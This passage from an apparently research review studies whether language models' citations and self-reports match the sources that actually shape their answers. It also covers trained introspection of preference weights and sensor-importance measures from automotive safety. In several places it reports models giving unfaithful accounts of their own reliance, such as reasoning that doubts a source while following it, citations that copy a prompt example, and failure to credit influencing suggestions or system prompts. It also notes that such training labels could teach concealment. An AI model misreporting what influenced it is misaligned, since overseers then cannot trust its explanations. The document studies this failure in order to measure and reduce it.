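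The ablations replaced sources with black frames, silence or blank tokens, so that the rest of the input stayed in place. The choice of filler mattered a great deal for text. Hiding one random passage behind blank tokens lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.03 per token, while overwriting it with the average of the model's internal input values lowered it by 1.70. Nearly all of the larger drop is damage from the filler, so it is weak evidence of the passage's own effect.

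The table shows Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's results on documents. The second column is the extra fall in log-probability per token when two sources are hidden, and the third is the chance that a marked source ranks above an unmarked one.

| Method | Effect of hiding its top two sources | Marked source ranks above unmarked | Top source is marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between answer and source | 0.22 | 76% | 53% |
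| Leave-one-out | 0.37 | 72% | 66% |
| ContextCite | 0.39 | 74% | 64% |
| OmniTrace | 0.35 | 83% | 70% |

Leave-one-out and ContextCite had the largest effects but the lowest overall agreement with the annotators. Their effects are large partly because both methods rank sources by the same hiding operation that the test uses, so Yan and colleagues treat them as a practical upper limit.

Agreement is low because people mark what supports an answer, whether or not the model's answer depended on it. Removing a marked passage has little effect if another marked passage contains the same fact or the model had already learned it in training. Hiding the marked sources had an effect of only 0.21 on this model. Noise probably also contributes. Most of the 15 sources barely affect the answer, so small random differences decide their order in an ablation ranking. This would explain why leave-one-out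 is worse than simple similarity over the whole ranking but better at putting a marked source first.

OmniTrace is biased towards longer sources because they have more tokens that can attract attention, and the annotators also slightly favoured longer sources. But a version with trained weights for the different parts of the attention mechanism had almost no length bias and still ranked marked sources above unmarked ones 82 percent of the time. Source length is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for OmniTrace's closer agreement with people.

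### OmniTrace and the models' own citations

The models' own citations agreed with the annotators less well than OmniTrace's labels did. Yan and colleagues measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of selected sources that the annotators marked with the share of marked sources that were selected, and is 1 for a perfect match. On document questions, OmniTrace's labels for Qwen3-Omni-30B had an F1 of 0.61, against 0.39 for the model's citations. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the figures were 0.48 and 0.22.

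A low F1 doesn't prove that a citation is unfaithful, because the model may have relied on an unmarked source and cited it accurately. Hiding sources tests faithfulness more directly. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on audio, hiding the sources that OmniTrace selected had 3.1 times the effect of hiding the same number of sources the model cited. The ratio was 1.7 on documents and about 1 on video.

This model gave at least one valid citation in 82 percent of its answers about documents, but in only 38 percent for audio and 31 percent for video. Of the 120 audio answers that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions. Asking for citations also lowered the model's accuracy on video from 72 to 55 percent, much as asking for a report lowered scores in Javadov and colleagues' study.

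The results for MiniCPM-o 4.5 were different. The documents and video seconds it cited affected its answers more than those OmniTrace selected, although the audio spans it cited affected them less. But OmniTrace worked poorly for this model on documents, where hiding the marked sources had about three times the effect of hiding OmniTrace's choices. Citations can therefore look faithful simply because the attention method they are compared with is weak. Leave-one-out scores would be a better standard. How far a user can trust a citation also depends on the model and the medium.

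### Each source's share of influence

Experimenters can also measure influence by changing what each source claims. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention. The sources were an analyst, a senior colleague, an outside institution and a third-party reference. Each could take a positive or a negative position, and the experiment covered all the combinations. A source's influence is then

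Δ = |average estimate when the source is positive − average estimate when it is negative|

and its share is its own Δ divided by the sum over all four sources. An equal share is 25 percent. Because the positions vary independently, no source gets credit for another that usually agrees with it, as happens when sources are correlated.

Pradhan and Goley also varied whether the analyst presented the claim with no support, with a valid method and valid statistics, or with the same method but statistics that the study could not have produced. In the retention scenario, for example, the analyst reported a margin of error so narrow that it would have required millions of customers, but the sample had 2,400. The table shows the range of the analyst's share across the six models.

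| Scenario | Bare claim | Valid method and statistics | Valid method, impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 17–29% | 44–72% | 40–60% |
| Return on advertising | 33–45% | 56–92% | 58–92% |
| Disease prevalence | 29–44% | 62–90% | 65–95% |

Pradhan and Goley write that a bare claim gets at most an equal share, but in their results its share exceeds 25 percent for every model in the last two scenarios. A model that simply averaged the four numbers would still give a larger share to a source whose positive and negative figures were further apart, so this need not mean that the models gave the analyst more weight.

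It makes sense that supported claims had more effect than bare ones. But the impossible statistics had nearly the same effect as the valid ones, and sometimes a larger effect, even though the models almost always detected the impossible margin of error when they reviewed the claim by itself.

The models' statements followed the same pattern. In cases where only the analyst disagreed, Pradhan and Goley asked the models which source they would rely on most. The models named the analyst in 7 to 36 percent of cases when the analyst made a bare claim, 78 to 100 percent when the claim came with valid statistics, and 76 to 100 percent when the statistics were impossible. Stated and measured reliance therefore agreed fairly well in direction, but neither depended on whether the statistics were possible, which an analyst could have checked in advance.

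The reasoning traces were a less reliable guide to each source's influence. In one retention case, the other sources pointed to about 82 percent and the analyst claimed 49 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's margin of error suspicious, then settled on 52 to 55 percent, which gives the analyst 82 to 91 percent of the weight. A reader who saw only the suspicion would have expected a much smaller weight.

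### Memory as a source

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) count the model's memory as a source, alongside users and documents. They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions with right or wrong claims from a user, a document or both. They used logistic regression to estimate how much the odds of a correct answer rise when the model already knows the answer, when the user asserts it and when a document does. Each source's share is its odds ratio divided by the sum of the three. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset, and memory's share averaged 44 percent.

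These shares can mislead because a source with no effect has an odds ratio of 1 and so still gets a positive share. For GPT-4o on mathematics questions, the odds ratios were 11.2 for memory, 1.2 for the user and 2.6 for the document, which makes the document's share 17 percent. On the log-odds scale, where no effect counts as zero, its share is 27 percent. Memory has by far the largest share on both scales, but a citation that can only point to a document cannot show this.

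### Agreement between behavioural measures

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) compared two ways of ranking sources by their effect on model behaviour. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about invented people, companies and places. The tables in a pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then attributed the tables to government agencies, newspapers, individuals or social media users, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. They presented every pair in both orders because many models tend to favour the first or the second table.

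One ranking of the four types of source came from direct contests between them, such as a newspaper against a government agency, and the other from contests between each type and a table labelled as having no source. The two rankings were identical for ten of the 13 models, and the average Kendall's tau was 0.87. A random ranking would match one time in 24. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users.

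Close agreement between the two rankings is easier to reach than agreement between behaviour and citations. Both rankings come from the same models answering the same questions, and both use the same change in probability. If each type of source adds a roughly fixed amount to the log-odds of its answer, both methods will recover the order of those amounts. For a citation to agree with behaviour, the model must also produce text that correctly describes the influence. That text can depend on matching words, an example in the prompt or a rule that every sentence must cite a document, none of which need affect the answer.

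Because the two rankings share a design, they can also share errors, so their agreement is better evidence that the measurement is repeatable than that it is accurate. Behavioural methods that differ more can disagree sharply, as the leave-one-out and sole-source tests do for redundant documents. Even the ranking against unsourced tables changed when Schuster and colleagues reworded the prompt to draw less attention to the sources, and only four of the 13 models kept the same order.

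Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and contrast, the stated preference was in the same direction as the measured one but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, favoured facts from younger people over facts from older people, yet named older people as more credible when asked. Stated preferences were also more similar across models than measured ones. As in the adviser recommendations, shared beliefs about what ought to matter could explain this.

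## Models given known weights and trained to report them

Stated weights can match a model's behaviour simply because both follow common beliefs about what ought to matter. Experimenters can rule this out by giving the model preferences that nobody would guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose according to random weights, then asked the models what the weights were.

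### Recovering weights from choices

Plunkett and colleagues set up 100 hypothetical agents, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. Each attribute's weight was drawn at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. An option's score was the sum of its attributes, each rescaled to its range and multiplied by its weight, and the agent always chose the option with the higher score. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 50 choices per agent, or 5,000 in all, without including the weights in the training data.

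The models might not have learned exactly the weights the researchers assigned, so the researchers estimated the weights the models actually used. They had each model make 50 new choices per agent, each in a separate conversation, and fitted a logistic regression to those choices, much as policy-capturing studies do with human judges. Each attribute counts as a source here, and its regression weight measures how strongly the model's choices respond to it.

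An example with two attributes shows how this works. Suppose condos differ only in floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, let d be option A's value minus option B's, divided by the attribute's range. The regression assumes that

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂

When the ceilings are equal and A's floor area is larger by half the range, d₁ is 0.5 and d₂ is 0. If the model chooses A in 82 percent of such pairs, the log-odds are ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5, so w₁ is about 3. When the floor areas are equal and A's ceiling is higher by half the range, d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 0.5. If the model chooses A in only 27 percent of these pairs, the log-odds are about −1, so w₂ is about −2. A larger floor area therefore makes the model more likely to choose an option, and a higher ceiling makes it less likely. If A leads by half the range on both attributes, the formula gives log-odds of about 0.5,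 so the model should choose A about 62 percent of the time.

The options in the experiment could differ in all five attributes at once, so the regression estimated the weights that best fitted all 50 choices together. If a model follows its rule perfectly, increasing the weights keeps improving the fit, so Plunkett and colleagues kept the estimates finite with a prior that favours weights near zero. The estimates therefore show how large the weights are relative to each other, but not where they lie on the scale from −100 to 100. Correlation is a suitable measure of agreement here because it ignores the scale.

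### Reported and recovered weights

Plunkett and colleagues obtained the stated weights by asking each model to make ten more decisions for each agent, but to output only how heavily it had weighted each attribute. Each request was in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't look back at its choices. They averaged the ten reports, and the table shows how these averages correlate with the weights recovered from choices.

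| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned weights and recovered weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Recovered weights and reports by the original, untuned model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Recovered weights and reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Recovered weights and reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights and reports before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
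| Native weights and reports after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The untuned models serve as a control for common sense because they had the same general knowledge about what shoppers want. Their reports were almost unrelated to the weights that the tuned models used, so the tuned models' reports must reflect something they learned from the choices. The tuned models' reports were still rough. Their correlation of 0.54 with the recovered weights means that they account for about 29 percent of the variation in those weights. Part of the shortfall is probably noise, because 50 choices can't determine five weights exactly.

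Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report more accurately. They showed each model the correct weights for 50 agents, tested it on the other 50, and repeated the process with the halves swapped. The model had never seen the tested agents' weights written out, so it couldn't copy them.

The training treated the assigned weights as correct, even though the models used slightly different weights in practice. The researchers thought these differences probably reflected common sense, such as a preference for larger condos, and they didn't want the models to improve just by learning to report them. A model that reported the assigned weights perfectly would score 0.84 or 0.87 against its own choices, so the trained reports came fairly close to that. They were also close to the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people, about 0.80.

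The last two rows of the table concern native weights, the ones a model uses without any preference training. The models chose on behalf of 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal. The gain shows that training models to report their weights also helped with preferences the researchers had not instilled. But models can use common sense for both the choices and the reports here, so this result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the one with random weights. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to use the scale. A model that prefers quiet appliances might at first give noise a weight of 80, meaning "important", and learn from the training examples that it should answer −80.

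### Choices that change before reports do

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open-weight Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to follow the assigned weights, which had a correlation of about 0.9 with their choices. But only the largest began to report those weights with any accuracy, and the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were negatively correlated with their choices.

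In a more lightly tuned version of the largest model, accurate reports appeared much later than accurate choices. At an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training), the correlation was 0.82 between assigned and recovered weights, but 0.25 between recovered and reported weights. At a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had received no training on reports. An auditor who tested only the early checkpoint might have wrongly concluded that such models can't report their weights.

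### The objection that models retrieve stored facts

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) considers *Self-Interpretability* the most carefully controlled positive result in this area, but argues that it doesn't establish introspection. One of its two conditions for introspection is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on something inside the model that the input doesn't reveal. Random weights and separate conversations satisfy this condition for an observer who sees a single conversation. But an observer who can sample many choices can also estimate the weights, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them.

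The second condition, second-order computation, requires a model to represent its own internal states and not merely react to them. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. This rule could be right nearly every time without monitoring anything as its own state.

*Self-Interpretability* does not establish whether this condition is met. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the model a fact such as "Macbeth prefers low ceilings". When asked, the model could recall this fact as it would recall the capital of France, without observing how it makes a decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this is possible and don't claim their models introspect. Their questions also concern stable preferences that apply to every choice an agent makes, not the process behind one decision. Singh and colleagues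 add that fine-tuning may install a task-specific mechanism instead of revealing a general ability.

The objection matters less for a behavioural audit, because a correct stored fact predicts the model's choices as well as introspection would. But a stored fact can become outdated if further training changes the model's choices and not its reports, and the two did differ at Atkinson and colleagues' early checkpoint. A stored fact about general preferences also can't reveal that a particular decision was unusual.

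Atkinson and colleagues looked inside their models for evidence that the reports and the choices have a common cause. They trained 32 pairs of adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. Both adapters in a pair learned the choices of the same new character, but one was trained on the early checkpoint and the other on the later one. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two patterns (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. Reporting relied most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Choosing relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models and on layer 49 in the others.

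This is evidence against the version of the objection in which the model stores a description of its preferences separately from the preferences themselves. It doesn't show that the model observes its decisions, since it could retrieve the same stored preference both to choose and to report. All the accurate models were also built on the later checkpoint, so other effects of longer training may have contributed to the difference. The location of the information also seems to matter in its own right. In a further experiment, Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer Qwen3 model, and its reports became much more accurate than when they trained all 40.

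### Why intervention is necessary

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) argues more generally that observed reports, however accurate, can't show what produced them. Suppose one assistant's reports depend on its internal state, and for a given prompt it credits the photo 70 percent of the time and the page 30 percent. Another assistant might ignore its internal state and choose between the same two reports at random, with the same probabilities. If it can do this for every prompt, no number of observed reports will distinguish the two assistants. An experimenter has to change the internal state while keeping the prompt the same, which would change the first assistant's reports but not the second's.

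Plunkett and colleagues' random weights are an intervention of roughly this kind, because the training changed the model's preferences while the question about them stayed the same. The comparison with the untuned models therefore shows that training on choices changed the reports. But the training could have affected choices and reports separately, so the comparison doesn't show that the reports come from the process that makes the choices.

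The paper also includes a small experiment on three open-weight models. The experimenters added a vector to a model's activations to steer its answers towards joy, anger, fear or calm. They then asked the unsteered model what it would say under one of these interventions. When the prompt contained example answers for the wrong emotion, all three models' predictions moved towards that emotion, by at most about 14 percent of the scale set by directly steered answers. This shows that examples can sway a model's predictions about itself. But the model making the prediction was never in the state it described, so the result is only indirect evidence about how models report a state they are in.

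### Training on the results of ablation

Reports about attribute weights describe how a model chooses in general. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe how part of a prompt, such as a hint, affected a specific answer. The models predicted whether the answer would change if that part were missing, and what the new answer would be. The researchers used ablation to determine the correct predictions. Models generally explained themselves better than other models trained to explain them. But the researchers trained a copy of each model to explain the original, which they kept fixed, so the copy was describing an earlier version of itself.

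Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to credit the information that had influenced their final answers, then measured influence again on each trained model's own answers. Each prompt contained a question and a piece of information that pointed to a known answer, such as a user's suggestion. The model answered once with the information and four times without it. Zhou and colleagues counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and in at most one of the four runs without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model didn't give the suggested answer with the information, or gave it in at least three of the runs without it. They left out cases where exactly two of those four runs gave the suggested answer.

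A yes-or-no label like this doesn't measure partial influence. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) uses a graded label, which is the fraction by which removing a piece of text reduces how often the model gives its usual answer. If the model gives that answer in nine runs out of ten with the text and in three out of ten without it, the label is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67.

Zhou and colleagues told the models to end each response with a line naming the information their answer depended on, or saying that there was none. To make training data, they kept a model's reasoning and answer but replaced this last line with one that matched the ablation result. The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI.

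The models' score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential information they credited and the share of non-influential information they didn't. A model that always gives credit, never gives credit or guesses at random scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Claude Opus 5.5 credited only 10 percent of the suggestions that had influenced it. GPT-5.5 credited 55 percent, but also 23 percent of those that had made no difference.

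The table shows how the open-weight models did on user suggestions before and after training.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions not credited | Non-influential suggestions credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

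The gain came from the ablation labels. When Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same training with the labels shuffled between examples, it scored 0.50. An instruction stating the ablation criterion raised the untrained model's score to only 0.56. The researchers also trained a version to acknowledge influence in its reasoning instead of in the last line. It scored 0.74 when they judged its reasoning, but 0.50 when they judged the last line, which is the one users see.

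The scores in the table still make the task look easier than it is. A simple rule that counts an answer as influenced by the suggestion whenever the two agree scores 0.76 to 0.89, mainly because a model that adopts a wrong suggestion has usually been influenced by it. The rule can't distinguish between answers that agree with the suggestion, since it counts them all as influenced. On these answers, training raised balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.68 to 0.82 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.64 to 0.74 for the Qwen-based DeepSeek model. These lower figures better measure what a user learns from the models' statements, since the user can already see whether the answer matches the suggestion.

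The trained models' most typical mistake was also to confuse agreement with influence. When a user correctly suggested that Monopoly has 32 houses, Qwen3-8B answered 32 and stated that it wouldn't have done so without the suggestion, but it had given the same answer in all four runs without one. Annotators examined 50 cases in which the model had wrongly credited a suggestion, and in 48 of them it would have given the same answer anyway.

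### Transfer to other kinds of information

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the models could also credit types of information that the training didn't cover. The table gives balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B. The four-type training included tool outputs and another AI's answers, but none of the types in the last three rows.

| Type of information | Untrained | Trained on user suggestions only | Trained on four types |
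|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User who claims expertise | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting tool outputs, because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing. In a separate check, it named nothing in 63 of 75 cases where a tool output had influenced the answer. Training on four types of input carried over to metadata and claimed expertise, but much of the gain depended on wording. When Zhou and colleagues rephrased the prompts, the gain fell from 0.24 to 0.04 on metadata and from 0.11 to 0.08 on claimed expertise. The training still raised balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on longer passages from another benchmark, which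 argue for a wrong answer to a science question.

The most relevant test for multi-source models used two pieces of information that pointed to different answers. Training raised the three models' balanced accuracy from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. But when the influential piece was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models credited it in only 8 or 9 percent of cases. A rule that credited whichever piece matched the final answer did at least as well overall as the trained models. Among pieces that matched the answer, which this rule can't tell apart, the trained models scored 0.69–0.74, compared with 0.48–0.56 before training.

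### Whether trained reports remain independent evidence

Agreement between a model's report and an ablation test is stronger evidence when the two could have been wrong in different ways. Training the model on ablation results makes them less independent. High accuracy on new questions is still an achievement, because the reports could be wrong there, but it mostly shows that the model has learned to predict the ablation test's outcome. Treating the report as a second confirmation of the test would therefore count the same evidence twice.

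The trained reports also miss whatever the leave-one-out test misses. If the pesto label and the shop's page both list cashews, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so training on such results would teach the assistant to report that neither influenced it. A leave-one-out check would then confirm that report. Zhou and colleagues trained mainly on prompts with one piece of information and used conflicting pieces when there were more, so this case didn't arise. They stress that "non-influential" means only that the answer didn't change. Information can reinforce an answer the model would have given anyway.

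Plunkett and colleagues' training on reports compromises the independence of the two measures less. The researchers trained the models on the assigned weights of some agents, then compared their reports on other agents with weights recovered from choices, which were not used in training. This design is possible only because the experimenters planted the weights themselves, and nobody knows the corresponding weights for an ordinary deployed model.

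Zhou and colleagues also checked how much their models' statements add to what an outsider could guess. Among answers that agreed with the suggestion, a classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer ranked a case where the suggestion had influenced the model above one where it had not 78 percent of the time. Adding the model's statement raised this to 87 percent. The statements therefore add some information, but an outsider could predict much of the influence without them. Because of this, Zhou and colleagues claim only that their models attribute answers more accurately, not that they introspect.

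An auditor who can rerun the model without a source should do so. A single extra run reproduced the four-run labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. This figure is slightly optimistic because the run was one of the four used to make the labels. The trained models' statements scored between 0.79 and 0.90 on user suggestions. Zhou and colleagues recommend using the statements alongside reruns in high-stakes settings, and warn that the same labels could be used to train a model to conceal influence.

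The statements are most useful when rerunning the model is impractical or impossible. With two pieces of information, the four-run test needs eight extra answers for every original one. A user who receives a single response usually can't remove the system prompt, and an auditor may be unable to remove an early tool output from a long task without changing the task itself. But the training failed on system prompts. Qwen3-8B still reported no influence from 72 percent of the system-prompt notes that had influenced it, so accuracy on inputs that an auditor can remove doesn't reliably indicate accuracy on inputs that they can't.

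## Sensor systems and safety engineering

Plunkett and colleagues knew the correct weights because they had trained them into the model. Engineers who build cars and aircraft don't have that advantage, but they can often work out how important a sensor is before any model runs. When several sensors measure the same quantity, engineers can weight each one by the inverse of its error variance. Many safety decisions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to brake for a pedestrian. For these, engineers start from the ways each part can fail.

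### From failure modes to fault trees

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. Engineers list each component, each way it can fail, and what that failure would do to the rest of the system. A car's camera might go dark, freeze on an old frame or lose contrast in low sun, and each of these has its own row in the analysis. Many teams then score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often the failure occurs and for how hard it is to detect, and multiply the scores:

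risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The product of the scores is only a rough guide. A failure with scores of 9, 2 and 2 and one with scores of 4, 3 and 3 both come to 36, even though the first could kill someone and the second probably couldn't.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, starting with an event that engineers want to prevent and tracing it back, through "and" and "or" conditions, to failures of individual parts. Minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of failures that can cause the event. If engineers know how likely each part is to fail, they can calculate the probability of the event.

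*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety analysis behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. In a simplified version, the car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect an obstacle. A single faulty sensor can neither prevent braking nor trigger it. The minimal cut sets for a missed pedestrian, meaning the smallest combinations of failures that cause the miss, are the three possible pairs of sensors.

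This design also requires less testing. In one example, the three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. If the sensors fail independently, these counts imply that the whole system misses about one pedestrian in 90,000. An engineer who tested only the complete car would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

### Three importance measures

Suppose that the camera misses a pedestrian with probability 0.10, the radar with probability 0.05 and the lidar with probability 0.02, and that they fail independently. The system fails if at least two sensors miss, so its failure probability Q is

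Q = (0.10 × 0.05) + (0.10 × 0.02) + (0.05 × 0.02) − 2 × (0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02) = 0.0078

The subtraction is necessary because the first three terms count the case where all the sensors fail three times.

Engineers have several ways to turn such a calculation into an importance for each sensor. Birnbaum importance is the difference that a sensor's failure makes:

Birnbaum(i) = Q if i has failed − Q if i is working

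Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of system failures to which the sensor contributes:

Fussell-Vesely(i) = P(all parts of at least one cut set containing i have failed) / Q

In a two-out-of-three system, this is simply the probability that the sensor has failed, given that the system has. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which system failures increase if the sensor is out of action:

risk achievement worth(i) = Q if i has failed / Q

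| | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the sensor fails | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| System failure probability if the sensor has failed | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.145 |
| System failure probability if the sensor is working | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Birnbaum importance | 0.068 | 0.116 | 0.140 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Risk achievement worth | 8.8 | 15.1 | 18.6 |

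The lidar ranks first and the camera last by Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth, while Fussell-Vesely importance reverses the order. The camera ranks first by Fussell-Vesely importance because it fails most often and is therefore involved in most system failures. A sensor's Birnbaum importance depends only on how often the other two sensors fail, not on how often it fails itself. The lidar ranks first by this measure because, without it, the car needs both of its weaker sensors to detect the pedestrian.

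The rankings suit different engineering decisions. A manager deciding which sensor to improve should choose the camera, because a perfect camera would cut the system's failure probability from 0.0078 to 0.001, while a perfect lidar would cut it only to 0.005. The lidar ranks first when the decision is which broken sensor should take the car off the road. An auditor therefore has to specify the decision before comparing a model's reliance on its sensors with their engineering importance.

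The leave-one-out test corresponds to risk achievement worth, since both compare the system with and without a working sensor. Fisher and colleagues' model reliance is also a ratio of the same form. For this system, the rank correlation between leave-one-out scores and Fussell-Vesely importance would be −1, although the system works exactly as designed. A stated-reliance report that each sensor has one vote in three would also accurately describe the system's rule, but would agree with neither ranking.

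The result also depends on what the car does when it loses a sensor. Suppose that without the lidar, it brakes whenever either remaining sensor detects something. It would then miss a pedestrian only if both sensors failed, with probability 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.005. This is lower than the original 0.0078, so an ablation scored by missed pedestrians would make the lidar look harmful. The car would also brake more often for obstacles that aren't there, which that score does not measure.

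### Shared causes of failure

These calculations assume that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues warn that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from its background, so they may miss the same stopped car. Suppose a shared cause makes both fail in 1 percent of encounters, while each sensor's overall failure probability stays the same. If the remaining failures are independent, the system fails with probability 0.0153, almost twice as often as before. The Fussell-Vesely values become 0.94 for the radar, 0.74 for the lidar and 0.39 for the camera, so the camera moves from first place to last.

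Removing one sensor at a time would barely reveal the change. Without the camera, the radar or the lidar, the system now fails in 6.0, 11.8 or 14.5 percent of encounters, respectively, compared with 6.9, 11.8 and 14.5 percent when all failures were independent. Removing two sensors doesn't help, because the car can't brake with only one. The main sign of trouble is that the intact system fails twice as often as the sensors' separate failure rates predict. To find the cause, the auditor would have to test the system on stationary objects.

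BMW's framework therefore estimates each sensor's performance separately for each hazardous scenario, and the example design trains the three channels on different datasets. It also moves from fault trees to Bayesian networks, which represent dependencies between uncertain quantities. A simple fault tree treats a sensor as either working or failed, so it counts a late detection as a complete failure even if the detection reduces the speed of a collision.

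Engineers who change one condition at a time to find what weakens a sensor can miss interactions between conditions, much as leave-one-out tests can miss interactions between inputs. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on how a sensor's detection distance depends on the position and angle of a stopped car, the speed of the approaching car and the rain. In the formula that generated the data, the angle matters only at high speed. An experiment with 100 runs, which changed one condition at a time and otherwise kept speed low, found no clear effect of angle. Another with 96 runs, which covered all 16 combinations of high and low values, found the effect and produced confidence intervals about a third narrower.

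### Sensor readings and users' claims

When a language model combines the sources, engineers no longer set the weights explicitly. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, tested how models respond when a user contradicts a sensor. For example, a smartwatch's motion data might indicate that someone is walking while they claim to be sitting at a desk. The researchers created 252 such conflicts and gave them to four open-weight models as four-option questions. Each model answered with no evidence, with only the sensor data, with only the user's claim, and with both.

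Zhang and colleagues generated the sensor data from statistical distributions, known sensor layouts and clinical reference ranges, and the data always supported the correct answer. They specified that the sensors should take priority over the user. This priority is a reference set in advance, like the annotated cameras in Javadov and colleagues' driving task, and no failure analysis supports it.

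The table shows how often the models chose the sensors' answer when they had both sources.

| Sensor data | Conflicts | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B | Qwen3-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion readings as numbers | 144 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Smart-home event logs | 48 | 10% | 10% | 8% | 38% |
| Labelled health indicators | 60 | 55% | 5% | 25% | 52% |

With the motion readings, every model chose the user's answer at least 90 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this authority inversion. The event logs, which contain readable details such as room names, were a partial exception. The largest model followed the logs in 37.5 percent of cases and the user in 62.5 percent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.083). The other three followed the user in 83 to 92 percent.

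The health indicators were a clearer exception, but only for the two Qwen models, which followed them much more often than they followed the user. These readings came with labels and personal baselines, such as a resting heart rate of 95 beats per minute against a usual 65. GLM never chose the user's answer, but it agreed with the sensors in only 25 percent of cases, the rate expected from random guessing. Llama chose neither source's answer in 83 percent of cases.

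These rates may show that the models couldn't interpret the sensor data, rather than that they understood it and trusted the user more. With only the sensor data, Qwen3-4B and Llama answered 28.6 to 40.5 percent of all the questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A model that can't interpret accelerometer readings has only one usable source in these conflicts. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the problem to encoding rather than to a judgement that sensors are unreliable. The problem still matters to an engineer because a sensor that the model can't read provides no protection, however precise it is.

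Measurements inside the models support this explanation. The researchers calculated what fraction of the internal change caused by each source pointed in directions that affect the choice between the four answers. The fraction was 0.03 to 0.08 for the motion readings and 0.07 to 0.17 for the user's claims. Llama's fraction for the readings was 0.027, slightly below the 0.031 expected from a random direction.

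Pushing the models' internal states towards the correct answer reversed 80 percent of their mistakes, while random pushes reversed none. This is weaker evidence about the cause of the mistakes, because the researchers derived the direction of the push from the weights that convert the internal state into an answer. A strong push in that direction should change the answer whatever caused the mistake.

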